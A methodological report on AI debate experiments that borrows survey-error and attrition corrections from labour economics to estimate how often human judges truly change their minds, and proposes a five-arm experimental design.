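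Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, analysed 25,314 of these reinterviews from the first half of 1981. Of the people first recorded as unemployed, 16.1% were outside the labour force according to the reinterview. In the ordinary survey data, 20.9% of unemployed people appeared to leave the labour force from one month to the next. The reinterview comparison, in which nobody could have moved, therefore produced an apparent exit rate more than three-quarters as high as the one in the monthly data that economists had been using to study real exits.

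A discrepancy between the original interview and the reinterview does not show which answer was wrong. In 80% of the reinterviews, the interviewer had the original answers, compared them with the new ones and tried to settle any conflict. In the other 20%, the interviewer could not see the original answers. Poterba and Summers used the 20% to estimate how often answers conflicted, and the 80% to estimate which answer tended to be right when they did. From these estimates they calculated the probability of each kind of mistake in a single interview.

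| True status | Recorded as employed | Recorded as unemployed | Recorded as outside the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 97.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Unemployed | 3.8% | 84.8% | 11.5% |
| Outside the labour force | 1.2% | 0.6% | 98.2% |

### Working back to the true flows

This table is the error matrix, *Q*. Its entry *q*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an interviewer records a person whose true status is *i* as having status *j*. The recorded flows form another three-by-three table, *F*, with a row for each status in the first month and a column for each status in the second. The true flows, which nobody observes, form a table of the same shape, *F*∗. If errors in the two months are independent, then on average:

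*F* = *Q*′ *F*∗ *Q*

The prime means that the rows and columns of *Q* are swapped. *Q* appears twice because each person can be misrecorded in each month. The left copy introduces the first month's errors, and the right copy introduces the second month's.

For example, about 96 million people were employed in both months. The chance that the survey recorded such a person correctly the first time and as outside the labour force the second time is 0.977 × 0.017, or about 1.7%. That makes 1.6 million false exits from the labour force every month, about half of the 3.2 million exits from employment in the raw data. An error rate below 2% can produce this many false exits because it applies to everyone whose status stayed the same, and they far outnumber the people whose status changed.

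To recover the true flows, one reverses the calculation:

*F*∗ = (*Q*<sup>−1</sup>)′ *F* *Q*<sup>−1</sup>

Here *Q*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of *Q*, the matrix that undoes multiplication by *Q*. With average monthly flows for 1977 to 1982, in millions of people, the results were:

| Move from one month to the next | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Employed to unemployed | 1.65 | 1.14 |
| Employed to outside the labour force | 3.16 | 0.75 |
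| Unemployed to employed | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Unemployed to outside the labour force | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Outside the labour force to employed | 2.81 | 0.35 |
| Outside the labour force to unemployed | 1.61 | 0.84 |
| All moves | 12.60 | 5.20 |

The correction removes more than half of the recorded transitions. The expected spell of unemployment rises from 2.2 months to more than 3.6, because many people who seemed to have stopped looking for work had only given a different answer. Economists had described unemployment as mostly brief and part of normal turnover, but the corrected figures made this much less convincing.

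### If judges' answers are wrong 5% of the time

Debate judges have only two possible states, favouring the right answer or favouring the wrong one. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but each recorded answer has a 5% chance of differing from what the judge believes, independently in each wave. A judge who favours the right answer appears to make a harmful reversal if the first record is accurate and the second is not, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. A judge who favours the wrong answer appears to make one if the first record is inaccurate and the second is accurate, which has the same probability. So 4.75% of judges seem to move from right to wrong, however many were right to begin with, and another 4.75% seem to move from wrong to right.

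The table compares this with the harmful reversals in the two experiments that counted them. Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) as the debaters and consultants, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used copies of GPT-4o (May 2024).

| Group | Judgements | Recorded harmful reversals | Expected from 5% errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, main debate group | 92 | 4 | 4.4 |
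| Carro, debate before discussion with people | 127 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Carro, debate before discussion with AI models | 105 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Carro, consultancy | 80 | 18 | 3.8 |
| COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges | 232 | 20 | 11.0 |
| COVID-19 consultancies, mainstream judges | 227 | 52 | 10.8 |

Errors alone could explain every harmful reversal in the first two groups. They could also explain most of the switching during the later discussions, when 28 of 232 judges changed their answers, since a 5% error rate would produce about 22 changes. They could not explain the reversals in either set of consultancies or the 19 corrections in the main debate group.

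Nobody has measured the error rate for debate judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge's written explanation contradicted 4% of the wrong debate verdicts recorded, or about 0.5% of all debate verdicts. At an error rate of 0.5%, the main debate group would contain only half a false reversal on average. But Khan and colleagues' judges had completed a trial period and read the arguments before they answered. Online participants choosing between two statements about mirror molecules before reading anything will guess more often. If 19% of judges guessed in both waves and the rest answered perfectly, a quarter of the guessers would move in each direction, which is again 4.75% of all judges.

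### Correcting a judge's table

In an invented experiment, 1,000 judges answer before and after a debate, and a retest has shown that 5% of recorded answers are wrong, whether the judge favours the right answer or the wrong one. The error matrix has 0.95 in the two cells for correct records and 0.05 in the other two. Its inverse has 0.95 and −0.05 in the same places, all divided by 0.90. The corrected number of harmful reversals is therefore:

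(0.95² × recorded reversals − 0.95 × 0.05 × judges recorded as staying put + 0.05² × recorded corrections) ÷ 0.90²

The first term allows for the chance that both records are correct. The second removes the false reversals that stable judges produce. The third makes a tiny adjustment for judges misrecorded twice. With 59 recorded reversals, 149 corrections and 792 judges who did not change, this gives (53.2 − 37.6 + 0.4) ÷ 0.81, or about 20. The same method gives the other cells.

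| | Stayed right | Harmful reversals | Corrections | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 441 | 59 | 149 | 351 |
| Corrected | 480 | 20 | 120 | 380 |

The corrected figures are those of the steady protocol from the start of the report, with ten times as many judges. Errors raise its recorded rate of harmful reversals from 4% to 12% and lower its break-even starting accuracy from 86% to 72%. Someone using the raw table would therefore reject debate for many groups of judges whom it would help.

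Errors distort the net change much less, which is an advantage of reporting verdicts alone. The net change is 9.0 percentage points in the recorded table and 10.0 in the corrected one, because symmetrical errors at a rate *e* multiply it by 1 − 2*e*.

It would be simpler to subtract the false reversals expected if nobody had changed their mind, but that overcorrects, because judges who really changed their minds can no longer produce false reversals in the usual way. Here it would remove 47.5 of the 59 reversals and leave 11.5 instead of 20.

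Errors distort a table of changes most when few people really change. Poterba and Summers's correction cut the monthly rate of leaving the labour force by about a third for teenagers, who change status often, and by about two-thirds for women aged 25 to 59, who change less. Similarly, in Carro and colleagues' results, correcting for a 5% error rate would reduce the four harmful reversals in the main debate group to about 0.5, but the 18 in consultancy only to 17.4. If the error rate was the same under both protocols, debate's advantage in avoiding harmful reversals was larger than in the raw counts.

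### Fewer than zero reversals

The correction formula can produce negative flows. For men aged 25 to 59, Poterba and Summers estimated a −4.8% probability of moving from outside the labour force into a job, compared with 8.1% in the raw data. Few men of that age were outside the labour force, so the estimates of how often interviewers misclassified them were imprecise. The uncertainty range included positive values, but the correction had clearly removed too many moves.

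Correcting judges' reversal counts for error could easily give a negative number. In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, the corrected number of harmful reversals reaches zero at an assumed error rate of about 5.6%, and at 7% it is −1.3 judges. A negative result could mean that the assumed error rate is too high, that the errors are not independent, or that the group happened to contain fewer false reversals than average. Four recorded reversals are too few to tell which. An analyst could rule out negative values, but an estimate of zero would then look more certain than it is.

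### Making the same mistake twice

The correction depends on errors being independent from one wave to the next. Abowd and Zellner describe the opposite extreme, in which everyone who is misclassified once is misclassified in the same way again. The totals are then wrong, but there are no false flows at all. Between the extremes, if the correlation between a judge's errors in the two waves is *ρ*, the share of stable judges who appear to move in each direction is:

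*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*)

With a 5% error rate, this is 4.75% when *ρ* is 0, about 2.4% when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. A judge who clicks the wrong answer by accident is unlikely to do it again, but one who misreads a statement may well misread it the second time too. An experimenter who estimated a single rate for both kinds of error and treated all the errors as independent would remove real changes along with false ones.

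Poterba and Summers tested how much this mattered by assuming that some people were more error-prone than others. When half the population made all the errors, the corrected flows moved at most 16% of the way back towards the raw figures. When a fifth made them all, the average correction was still 72% as large as before, although two flows moved more than halfway back. The broad conclusion held, but they did not consider that particular kinds of mistake might persist.

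Later research suggests that this omission is serious. Feng, Hu and Sun (2022), in *Rotation group bias and the persistence of misclassification errors*, argue that a person's answer can depend on their previous answer as well as on the truth. This could help explain a puzzle in the CPS, where households report more unemployment in their first interview than in later ones. In the mid-1970s, the difference between first-time households and the whole sample was about 10%. Flaim and Hogue mention one possible reason, among others, which is that people learn which answers shorten the interview.

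*A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics* (Feng, Hu and Sun, 2025) allows for persistence in both the errors and people's true labour-force histories, and finds that the raw data understate movement, the reverse of the usual conclusion. This can happen because someone who repeats an old answer after their situation has changed hides a real transition. A judge who has privately changed sides but wants to seem consistent would also hide a real change, and a correction that assumed independent errors would then move the estimate further from the truth.

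Researchers also disagree about the size of the errors. *Are Labor Market Indicators Telling the Truth?* (Shibata, 2019) compares three estimates of how often interviewers record unemployed people as outside the labour force: 9.5% from Abowd and Zellner, 11.5% from Poterba and Summers, and 20.2% from a 2013 study by Feng and Hu, which covers later years and does not use reinterviews. Even for the same period, estimates depend on which reinterviews are used. Abowd and Zellner used only those in which the interviewer could see the original answers, and their corrections lowered the various flows by 8% to 49%, while those of Poterba and Summers lowered the overall number of moves by 59%.

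Shibata's own method uses three successive answers from each person and needs no reinterviews. Someone recorded as unemployed, then outside the labour force, then unemployed again may well have been unemployed throughout. The model treats true status as a hidden sequence in which next month's status depends only on this month's. It estimates the error rates and true flows that best explain the recorded histories. Its probabilities always stay between 0 and 100%, while those from the older corrections sometimes don't.

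Using such a model on debates with a credence after every round would be risky, because it could treat a brief change of mind as a recording error and erase the persuasion that the experiment was meant to measure. In the New York debate about "The Cool War", for example, the judge leaned the wrong way for only one round before the honest debater won them back. The model also assumes that a judge's next state depends only on the current one, which is a poor fit because a judge who has just switched is probably easier to move back than one who has held the same view for four rounds.

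The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes flows going back to 1990, which its researchers have reconciled with the official totals and seasonally adjusted. Miller and Doherty's *Evaluation of a Modified Gross Flows Estimator for The Current Population Survey*, which covers 2003 to 2023, continues the research on that reconciliation. But flows that add up to the right net change can still contain false moves in both directions, as Flaim and Hogue pointed out about an earlier method of making the flows match the totals.

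### The interviewers who could see the first answers

Reinterview answers conflicted with the original ones in 5.4% of cases when the interviewer could not see the originals, but in only 3.0% when the interviewer could. The two rates should have been about the same, since the survey's staff had assigned households to the two sets of reinterviews beforehand. Poterba and Summers suspect that some interviewers used the original answers as a guide, which spared them the work of resolving conflicts.

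A judge who answers the same question twice in one session can repeat the first answer from memory. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, only a short debate and an attention check separated the two answers. Judges who remember their first answer, or can still see it on the screen, will look more stable than they are, because they can repeat a guess they would otherwise have changed.

Memory would also make a retest underestimate the error rate. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, so that 9.5% of judges would give conflicting answers if they had forgotten their first one. If memory hides as large a share of these conflicts as the visible answers did in the CPS, the retest would find conflicts among only 5.2% of judges and put the error rate at 2.7%. That might be the right correction if judges remember their first answer equally well after a debate. But if three rounds of argument make them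 forget it, the data will contain more false moves than the retest predicts.

### A retest without a debate

A useful retest would therefore match the debate condition in everything except the relevant arguments. The experimenter would recruit all judges in the same way and assign them at random to the debate or the retest. Retest judges would answer the question, read an unrelated debate for as long as the other group reads the relevant one, and then answer the question again. The wording and layout would be the same both times, and judges would not see their first answer. Neither group should know in advance that they will be asked the question again.

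A debate about a short story would be a safer filler than another of Carro and colleagues' existing debates. Those cover ten topics, and in all ten the true general statement affirms a scientific achievement and the false one denies it. If judges of a supersonic-flight question were given a persuasive debate about exoplanets, they might become more willing to believe in other achievements, and the retest would then record real persuasion as error.

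The CPS reinterview had an advantage over any retest of opinions because it asked about employment in a past week, which is fixed. A judge can think again during the filler and honestly reach a different answer. This hardly affects the estimate of what debate adds, because judges in the debate group can reconsider too, but it does matter for filling in the error matrix, where real changes need to be separated from errors. If a judge's two answers conflict, the experimenter could show the judge both and ask whether they had slipped, guessed or changed their mind. This should happen only after the second answer is recorded, given what happened when interviewers saw the answers too early. The explanations would be only a rough guide, since participants in the Finnish discussions were poor at reporting their own changes of opinion.

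One retest also cannot show whether errors are as common after a debate as before it. Judges who have read three rounds of argument probably guess less. Suppose that 70% of judges favour the right answer throughout, and that the error rate falls from 10% in the first wave to 2% in the second. The recorded share of right answers rises from 66.0% to 69.2%, although nobody has changed their mind. Errors no longer cancel even in the totals, and a debate that only made people answer more carefully would seem to have taught them something. To correct for this, the experimenter needs a separate error matrix for each wave, *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub>:

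*F*∗ = (*Q*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>)′ *F* *Q*<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>

Estimating *Q*<sub>2</sub> means asking some debate judges a third time, after another unrelated text.

The retest group would also have to be large. If the true error rate is 5%, a retest of 100 judges would typically give an estimate between 2% and 8%. With an estimate of 2%, about 2.7 of the four harmful reversals in Carro and colleagues' main debate group would be real, and with 8% the corrected number would be negative. With 400 judges, the range would narrow to about 3.4% to 6.6%, which is still too wide to settle whether those four judges changed their minds.

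## Judges who are missing from the data

Even a retest of 400 judges measures errors only among those who finish it. Every figure in a debate experiment has the same limitation, because some candidates never qualify, some judges quit and researchers discard some answers. According to *Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, most experimenters ignore attrition, the loss of participants between recruitment and the final data.

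Screening judges before their first answer only limits who the result applies to, and can't create a change of mind. Dropout during a session and exclusion afterwards are more dangerous, because both can depend on how the session went. Judges can also be partly missing from the data. If some complete 14 sessions and others complete four, an average over sessions mostly describes those who completed 14.

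### When loss is harmless

Suppose 100 judges answer a question, 50 of them correctly, and the debate changes nobody's mind. Twenty of the judges who were wrong get bored and leave before answering again. An experimenter who compares all 100 first answers (50% right) with the 80 second answers (50 right, or 62.5%) will find a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Comparing the first and second answers of only the 80 judges who stayed removes the error, since they were 62.5% right both times.

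Following the same judges doesn't prevent bias if dropping out depends on how a judge's mind changed. Suppose a debate produces 20 corrections and 20 harmful reversals among 100 judges, and half of the judges who reversed are so confused that they quit before answering again. The remaining 90 judges show 20 corrections and 10 reversals, so accuracy appears to rise by 11 points when the true net change is zero.

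An experimenter can correct for missing judges if quitting depends on a judge's first answer but not on whether the judge would have changed it. For example, judges who begin wrong may be more likely to quit, but the ones who quit would have changed their minds as often as the ones who stayed. The correction and reversal rates are then still right on average, but the starting accuracy is too high. The experimenter can fix this by combining those rates with the starting accuracy of everyone recruited, which is a good reason to keep the first answers of people who quit.

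Ziliak and Kniesner (1996), in *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*, used an American panel survey that had lost 40% of its original members in 13 years, and found that the loss made little difference to their estimates of how pay affects men's working hours. They studied changes within the same person, which removes lasting differences between people who stay and people who leave. Before-and-after tables have only some of this protection, because a judge who starts out right has no room to improve.

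### A swing in the polls with few swing voters

Attrition can look like people changing their minds, as it did in the 2012 US presidential election. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in mid-September. After their first televised debate, on October 3, Romney led in nine of the next 12 polls. Commentators concluded that he had won over Obama's voters.

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports that Obama's share in Pew Research polls fell from 51% in September to 46% just after the debate. The share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 also fell by five points, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had altered people's memories of an election four years earlier, or Pew had reached different kinds of people. The polls couldn't show which explanation was right, because Pew had interviewed different people each time.

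The researchers had a panel of Xbox users whom they invited to answer a short survey every day, and 83,283 people had answered at least once before the debate. The panel was 93% male and mostly under 30, so the researchers divided the electorate into thousands of cells by age, sex, race, education and state. They estimated support for Obama in each cell and weighted the cells by their share of voters in 2008. With this adjustment, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it did in the ordinary polls.

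They then also adjusted for the party, ideology and 2008 vote that each person had reported on joining. The drop shrank to between two and three points, because for about two weeks after the debate Democrats had been less willing than Republicans to take the survey.

Suppose a panel has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and 95% of each group support their own party's candidate, so Obama has 50%. If ten Democrats stop answering, he has the support of an average of 38 of the remaining 40 Democrats and 2.5 of the 50 Republicans, which is 45% of those still answering. His measured support falls five points even though nobody has changed their mind. Counting each remaining Democrat as 1.25 people restores the 50%.

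Gelman and colleagues could look at individual switches among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after it. After weighting, they estimate that 0.5% of the electorate moved from Obama to Romney and 0.2% moved from Romney to Obama. About 3% changed their answer in any way, though some of those changes were probably mistakes in answering. The most common change was from Obama to "other", which included the undecided.

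The weighting assumes that Democrats who skipped the survey resembled Democrats with the same characteristics who took it. If those who skipped it were the ones who had lost faith in Obama, the real swing was larger. A separate panel run by the research organisation RAND makes a larger swing unlikely. RAND paid its 3,666 members two dollars per interview and about 80% responded, so few people were missing. Counting only supporters of the two main candidates, Obama's lowest point after the debate was 51% in the RAND panel and 50% in the adjusted Xbox panel. In Pew's polling, he fell from 55% to 48%.

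### When people leave because of what happens to them

In an experiment, the treatment itself can change who responds, as an outside event did in the election polls. Between 1971 and 1974, an experiment in Gary, Indiana, guaranteed an income to mostly black, single-parent families. It began with 1,799 families and ended with 967, a loss of 46%, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

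Wise and Hausman (1979), in *Attrition Bias in Experimental and Panel Data*, investigated whether this loss had distorted the results. Ziliak and Kniesner explain that people with high wages received no payments under the scheme and so had less reason to stay. Whatever made them high earners could also affect the earnings that the experiment was trying to explain. When Wise and Hausman modelled who left, the estimated effect of the payments did not change. A large loss can therefore be harmless, but they had to model people's reasons for leaving to show that it was.

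Missing answers can also hide the changes a survey is meant to measure. The US labour-force survey samples addresses, so people who move house, including those who move to start a job, disappear from the matched records. Abowd and Zellner report that about 15% of the records eligible for matching lacked data for one of the two months. In their example for December 1982, 8.7% of people who were unemployed in November had no December answer, compared with 6.5% of those who were employed. Abowd and Zellner estimated each missing status from the person's known status and the totals from the full survey. This changed the estimated flows between employment statuses by between −12% and +15%.

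Participants in online experiments can also quit with one click. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology experiments in which 30–50% of participants dropped out, at rates that differed between conditions. In one experiment, people who had to justify their views on guns appeared to become more supportive of gun control. But 36% of them had quit, mostly opponents of gun control, while nobody had quit the control group, according to *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, a Pacific Standard article about the research.

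Suppose each group starts with 50 supporters and 50 opponents of gun control, and 28 of the 36 people who quit are opponents. Supporters then make up 42 of the remaining 64, or 66%, compared with 50% in the control group. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the comparison includes only the people who stayed until the end.

A debate also takes more work than most control conditions. Judges who find the arguments confusing or dislike seeing their own view attacked may be more likely to drop out. In another experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two short instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway.

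### The 17 judges who saw no debates

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 68 judges chosen from 650 candidates. Rahman and colleagues first shortlisted 158 candidates for clear and consistent survey answers, then dropped those who had answered too quickly or not thoroughly enough. This screening came before the judging, so it can't have produced the improvement in debate. But people who fill in surveys so carefully may also weigh arguments more carefully than the candidates who were left out.

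The researchers picked 51 judges for the debates based on how well they had handled the consultancies, and left out the other 17. Some of debate's ten-point advantage in final accuracy could therefore come from having better judges. Suppose the 17 completed an average number of consultancies, 112 of the 448, and always believed the consultant. They would have been right in half of them, or 56. The other 51 judges would then have been right in 213 of their 336 consultancies, or 63%, and debate's advantage among the people who judged both would be about seven points.

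Selection alone is very unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the 17 judges would need to have been right in only 30% of their consultancies, far worse than chance. The researchers could measure the effect of selection directly by comparing the 51 judges' accuracy in debates with their accuracy in consultancies.

They also removed incomplete or abnormally short sessions, and they don't report how many they removed from each protocol. Removing a session that a careless judge rushed through may do no harm. But an incomplete session could belong to a judge who gave up after a confusing second round, and the experiment needed that judge's final answer.

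Nor did every judge necessarily complete the same number of sessions. The researchers assigned each judge at most 15 claims, and people who enjoy judging, or are good at it, may do more of them. Suppose that five judges complete 14 debates each and gain ten points on average, while five others complete four each and gain nothing. The average gain is 7.8 points per debate but only 5 points per judge. The figure per debate suits a developer whose keenest judges will do most of the work, and the figure per judge says more about people in general. (The New York judges decided how many rounds to hear, which creates a similar imbalance within a single debate.)

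### What happened to a quarter of the recruits

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, a loss of 27%. The five groups in their results add up to 493 judges, so another 14 are missing. Even if all 14 belonged in the main debate group and had abandoned a right answer, which is unlikely, that group would still have a net gain of one judge with the right answer.

Some of the missing 27% were removed deliberately, which was mostly harmless. When too many recruits held the same general belief about a topic, the researchers used a script to remove some of them at random. Random removal doesn't bias the correction and reversal rates of people who share a belief, but it changes the mix of beliefs in the group. In the main debate group, judges with the true general belief gained 8.5 points and those with the false one gained 24.4, for an overall gain of 16 points in a group split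 about evenly. In a population where 70% held the true belief, the same results would imply an overall gain of about 13 points.

The researchers also excluded people who answered too quickly or failed an attention check, which came after the debate or consultancy and asked about an uncontroversial point on the same subject. Passing the check could depend on the protocol, because a judge can skim a debate transcript but has to take part in a consultancy conversation. If skimmers tend to repeat their first answer, excluding them makes a debate look more effective than it was for everyone who received it. Adding back ten skimmers who repeated their first answer would lower the main group's gain from 16.3 points to 14.7.

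A developer who would also reject inattentive judges may prefer the higher figure. Still, running the attention check before the debate would be safer, because the protocol can't yet have affected who passes.

The two groups that later discussed the question probably lost judges for another reason as well. Their judges had to stay for the discussion, so anyone who left after reading the debate would be missing from the pooled debate results, even though they had already given the second answer those results require.

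### The worst case

Carro and colleagues don't break the exclusions down by protocol, so the number missing from any one group is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the main debate group is missing, leaving 92 of 123 judges. The table shows how the 31 missing judges could change the result.

| Assumption about the 31 missing judges | Net change among all 123 |
|---|---|
| They changed their minds like everyone else | +16 points |
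| All moved from right to wrong | −13 points |
| All moved from wrong to right | +37 points |
| 13 began right and 18 wrong, and all ended wrong | +2 points |
| 13 began right and 18 wrong, and all ended right | +27 points |

If a share *m* of the group is missing and the rest show a gain of *g*, the true net change must lie in this range:

(1 − *m*)*g* − *m* to (1 − *m*)*g* + *m*

With *g* at 16 points, the bottom of the range stays above zero only if less than about 14% of the group is missing.

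The last two rows of the table show the value of keeping first answers, assuming the missing judges started out as accurate as the rest. A judge who began wrong can't make a harmful reversal, so the range is half as wide, and even its lower end is a small gain. Carro and colleagues asked for a first answer before the debate, so they may have one for many of the people they excluded.

The extremes are unlikely to be true, but they are useful because they require no assumptions about why judges left. An experiment with very little attrition could settle the argument by reporting them.

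### Trimming the fuller group

Trimming bounds give a narrower range but require an assumption. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 100 judges to a debate and 100 to a retest with no relevant arguments. In the debate group, 72 finish and 45 of them are right. In the retest group, 90 finish and 45 of them are right. Among those who finish, judges appear to be more accurate after the debate (62.5%) than after the retest (50%).

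Suppose everyone who would finish the debate would also finish the easier retest. The 90 retest judges then include about 72 who would have finished either task and 18 who would have quit the debate. Nobody knows which 18, so the experimenter calculates the result for the two extreme cases. If all 18 were right, 27 of the other 72 were right (37.5%), and debate's advantage is 25 points. If all 18 were wrong, 45 of the other 72 were right (62.5%), and debate has no advantage. Without the assumption, debate's advantage across all the recruits could be anywhere from −10 to +28 points.

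The narrower range applies only to judges who would finish both tasks. The assumption also fails if some people would enjoy a debate but quit a dull retest. In that case, equal dropout rates are weak evidence that the remaining judges are comparable, because different kinds of people could have left each group.

### Weighting judges by where they started

Reweighting counts some of the remaining judges more heavily to stand in for similar judges who are missing. If only half of the judges whose first answers were wrong finish, each one who finishes counts twice. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* distinguishes dropout that depends on what the researchers recorded, which weights can correct, from dropout that depends on what they didn't record. Weights based on first answers would fix the example in which bored judges left, but not the one in which judges left because they had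 just changed their minds.

The same method can correct an imbalance between two groups, whatever caused it. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the main debate group began with fewer right answers and more judges with false general beliefs than the consultancy group. The table applies the consultancy group's results to the debate group's mix of judges.

| General belief and first answer | Consultancy judges | Right after consultancy | Debate judges | Expected right if they had had consultancy |
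|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, right answer | 29 | 18 | 29 | 18.0 |
| True belief, wrong answer | 19 | 10 | 18 | 9.5 |
| False belief, right answer | 12 | 5 | 9 | 3.8 |
| False belief, wrong answer | 20 | 6 | 36 | 10.8 |
| All | 80 | 39 (49%) | 92 | 42.0 (46%) |

The debate judges were right 58% of the time, so debate's advantage after reweighting is about 12 points. That is between the nine-point gap in the raw verdicts and the 19-point gap in net change. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. The calculation also assumes that debate and consultancy judges in the same row were otherwise alike, but the researchers' exclusions could have made them differ.

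### Recruiting people to replace the missing

An experimenter can also recruit a fresh sample from the same population and ask its members the question only after a debate. Suppose 200 people give a first answer and half are right. Then 150 of them finish the debate, and their accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The fresh judges, whom the experimenter pays well enough that nearly all of them finish, are right 55% of the time, so the real gain is five points instead of ten. For the original 200 to match the fresh judges, the 50 who left would have to be right only 40% of the time after a debate, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55.

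This assumes that the first question doesn't affect the answer to the second. Labour surveys give reason to doubt that, because households report more unemployment in their first interview than in later ones. A judge who has already committed to an answer may defend it, so a difference between the two groups could come from the early question rather than from attrition. A fresh sample also gives only the total, so it can show that 40% of the missing judges would have ended up right, but not how many would have abandoned a correct answer.

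## A design that would show whether judges approach the truth

Most of what researchers know about human judges in debates of several rounds comes from four experiments.

| Experiment | Debaters | What judges reported | Compared with | Sessions per judge | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 (2023) | Credence before the debate and after every round | Consultancy, added partway through | About 22 | None reported |
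| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | Credence at the end only | Consultancy, and no help on other questions | About 45 | 9 of 30 judges, before the main test |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o (2024) | Answer and confidence rating, before and after | Consultancy, with a larger group of judges | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | 17 of 68 judges left out of the debates, and an unknown number of sessions |
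| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Answer and confidence rating, before and after | Consultancy | 1 | About 27% of recruits |

None of the four had a retest group, so it is unknown how many of the recorded harmful reversals were slips or guesses. They also had no follow-up to check whether corrected judges still held the right answer a week later.

Khan and colleagues asked judges for only one credence, so their data can't show who changed their mind. Michael and colleagues tracked judges' beliefs throughout, but those judges had almost no opinion to begin with. In the other two experiments, judges already had opinions and were asked for them twice. But in one, the researchers hand-picked the debate judges, and in the other, the researchers don't report assigning judges to protocols at random, so differences between debate and consultancy could partly be differences between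 the judges.

A single answer per judge is least informative when an experiment finds no benefit, as in the two 2022 studies by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The arguments may have changed nobody's mind, or they may have corrected a fifth of the judges and misled another fifth. A developer would look for stronger arguments in the first case and for judges who are harder to mislead in the second.

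### Five groups of judges

One experiment could fill all these gaps. It would randomly assign each judge to one of five arms and give them four questions on unrelated topics, all in that arm.

| Arm | What the judge reads | When the judge gives a credence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Five rounds, with 100 words from each debater per round | Before, after each round |
| Consultancy | Five rounds, with 200 words per round from one adviser, who is right half the time | Before, after each round |
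| Neutral text | A 1,000-word background article on the topic, in five parts, which doesn't settle the question | Before, after each part |
| Retest | 1,000 words of a debate about an unrelated short story, in five parts | Before, after each part |
| End-only debate | The same debates as the first arm | Once, at the end |

The retest arm shows how much answers drift when judges learn nothing relevant. The neutral text shows how much they improve by reading and thinking about the subject for ten minutes. If judges learn as much from the neutral text as from the debate, the arguing has added nothing.

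Every judge reads all five rounds, because averages by round are hard to interpret when judges choose when to stop. The debaters never see the credences. Judges place each credence on a single line that runs from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, so nobody can use 0 to mean a guess. Each judge earns a small bonus, set by applying a proper scoring rule to one of their credences picked at random, which gives them a reason to report every credence carefully.

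Judges would read finished transcripts and not question the models. This loses some realism, but it lets many judges read the same debate and gives them the same role in debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues compared a debate that people read with a consultancy they took part in. Khan and colleagues avoided this mismatch in some sessions by having GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant, so the human judge only had to read the exchange and decide. Debate beat consultancy in both that version and the live one.

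### Reporting consultancy by the adviser's side

Researchers should publish the consultancy results separately for consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one. In the COVID-19 experiment, the totals suggested that misleading consultants had persuaded about three-quarters of the mainstream judges who began right, but the experiment's own breakdown puts the figure at 61% (in 76 sessions). It also shows that among mainstream judges who began right and whose consultant agreed with them, 9% still abandoned the right answer (in 68 sessions).

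Combining the published rows for all judges, verdicts were right in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with a misleading one. For an adviser who is right with probability *m*, that suggests:

accuracy after consultancy = 0.84*m* + 0.37(1 − *m*)

At an *m* of one half, this gives about 60%, the figure the researchers report. It reaches 70%, the accuracy after debate, when *m* is about 0.7. So an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time might have made these judges more accurate than the debate did. This estimate is rough because judges may trust an adviser more once they learn it is usually right, and its mistakes would then mislead them more. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was usually right, and people who researched its answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

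A developer choosing between debate and ordinary use of a model needs a sixth arm, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. The comparison with the retest can show, without this arm, whether debate moves judges towards the truth.

### What the end-only arm can detect

The end-only arm tests whether asking judges for a first answer changes how a debate affects them, by leading them to defend or doubt that answer. Random assignment should make judges in this arm as accurate at the start as the others, so if their final credences differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier questioning caused the difference.

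The end-only arm can miss an effect of asking the first question, because its judges have no first answer to compare with their last. Suppose the question makes some judges stubborn, which prevents five corrections and five harmful reversals in every hundred judges. Final accuracy is then the same in both debate arms, even though the recorded numbers of corrections and harmful reversals are too low.

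If the two debate arms differ, the cause could be the first question or the four asked between rounds. A group that reported only before and after the debate would separate these two effects. I would add this group only if a pilot showed a difference between the arms.

### Questions that allow movement in both directions

The experiment would use 60 questions in three equal sets. Before any debate, about a quarter of judges should be right on the first set, half on the second and three-quarters on the third. The experimenters would sort the questions using answers from a separate group of people. If they used the judges' own first answers instead, some questions would fall into the lowest set by chance, and judges' accuracy on them would appear to improve afterwards.

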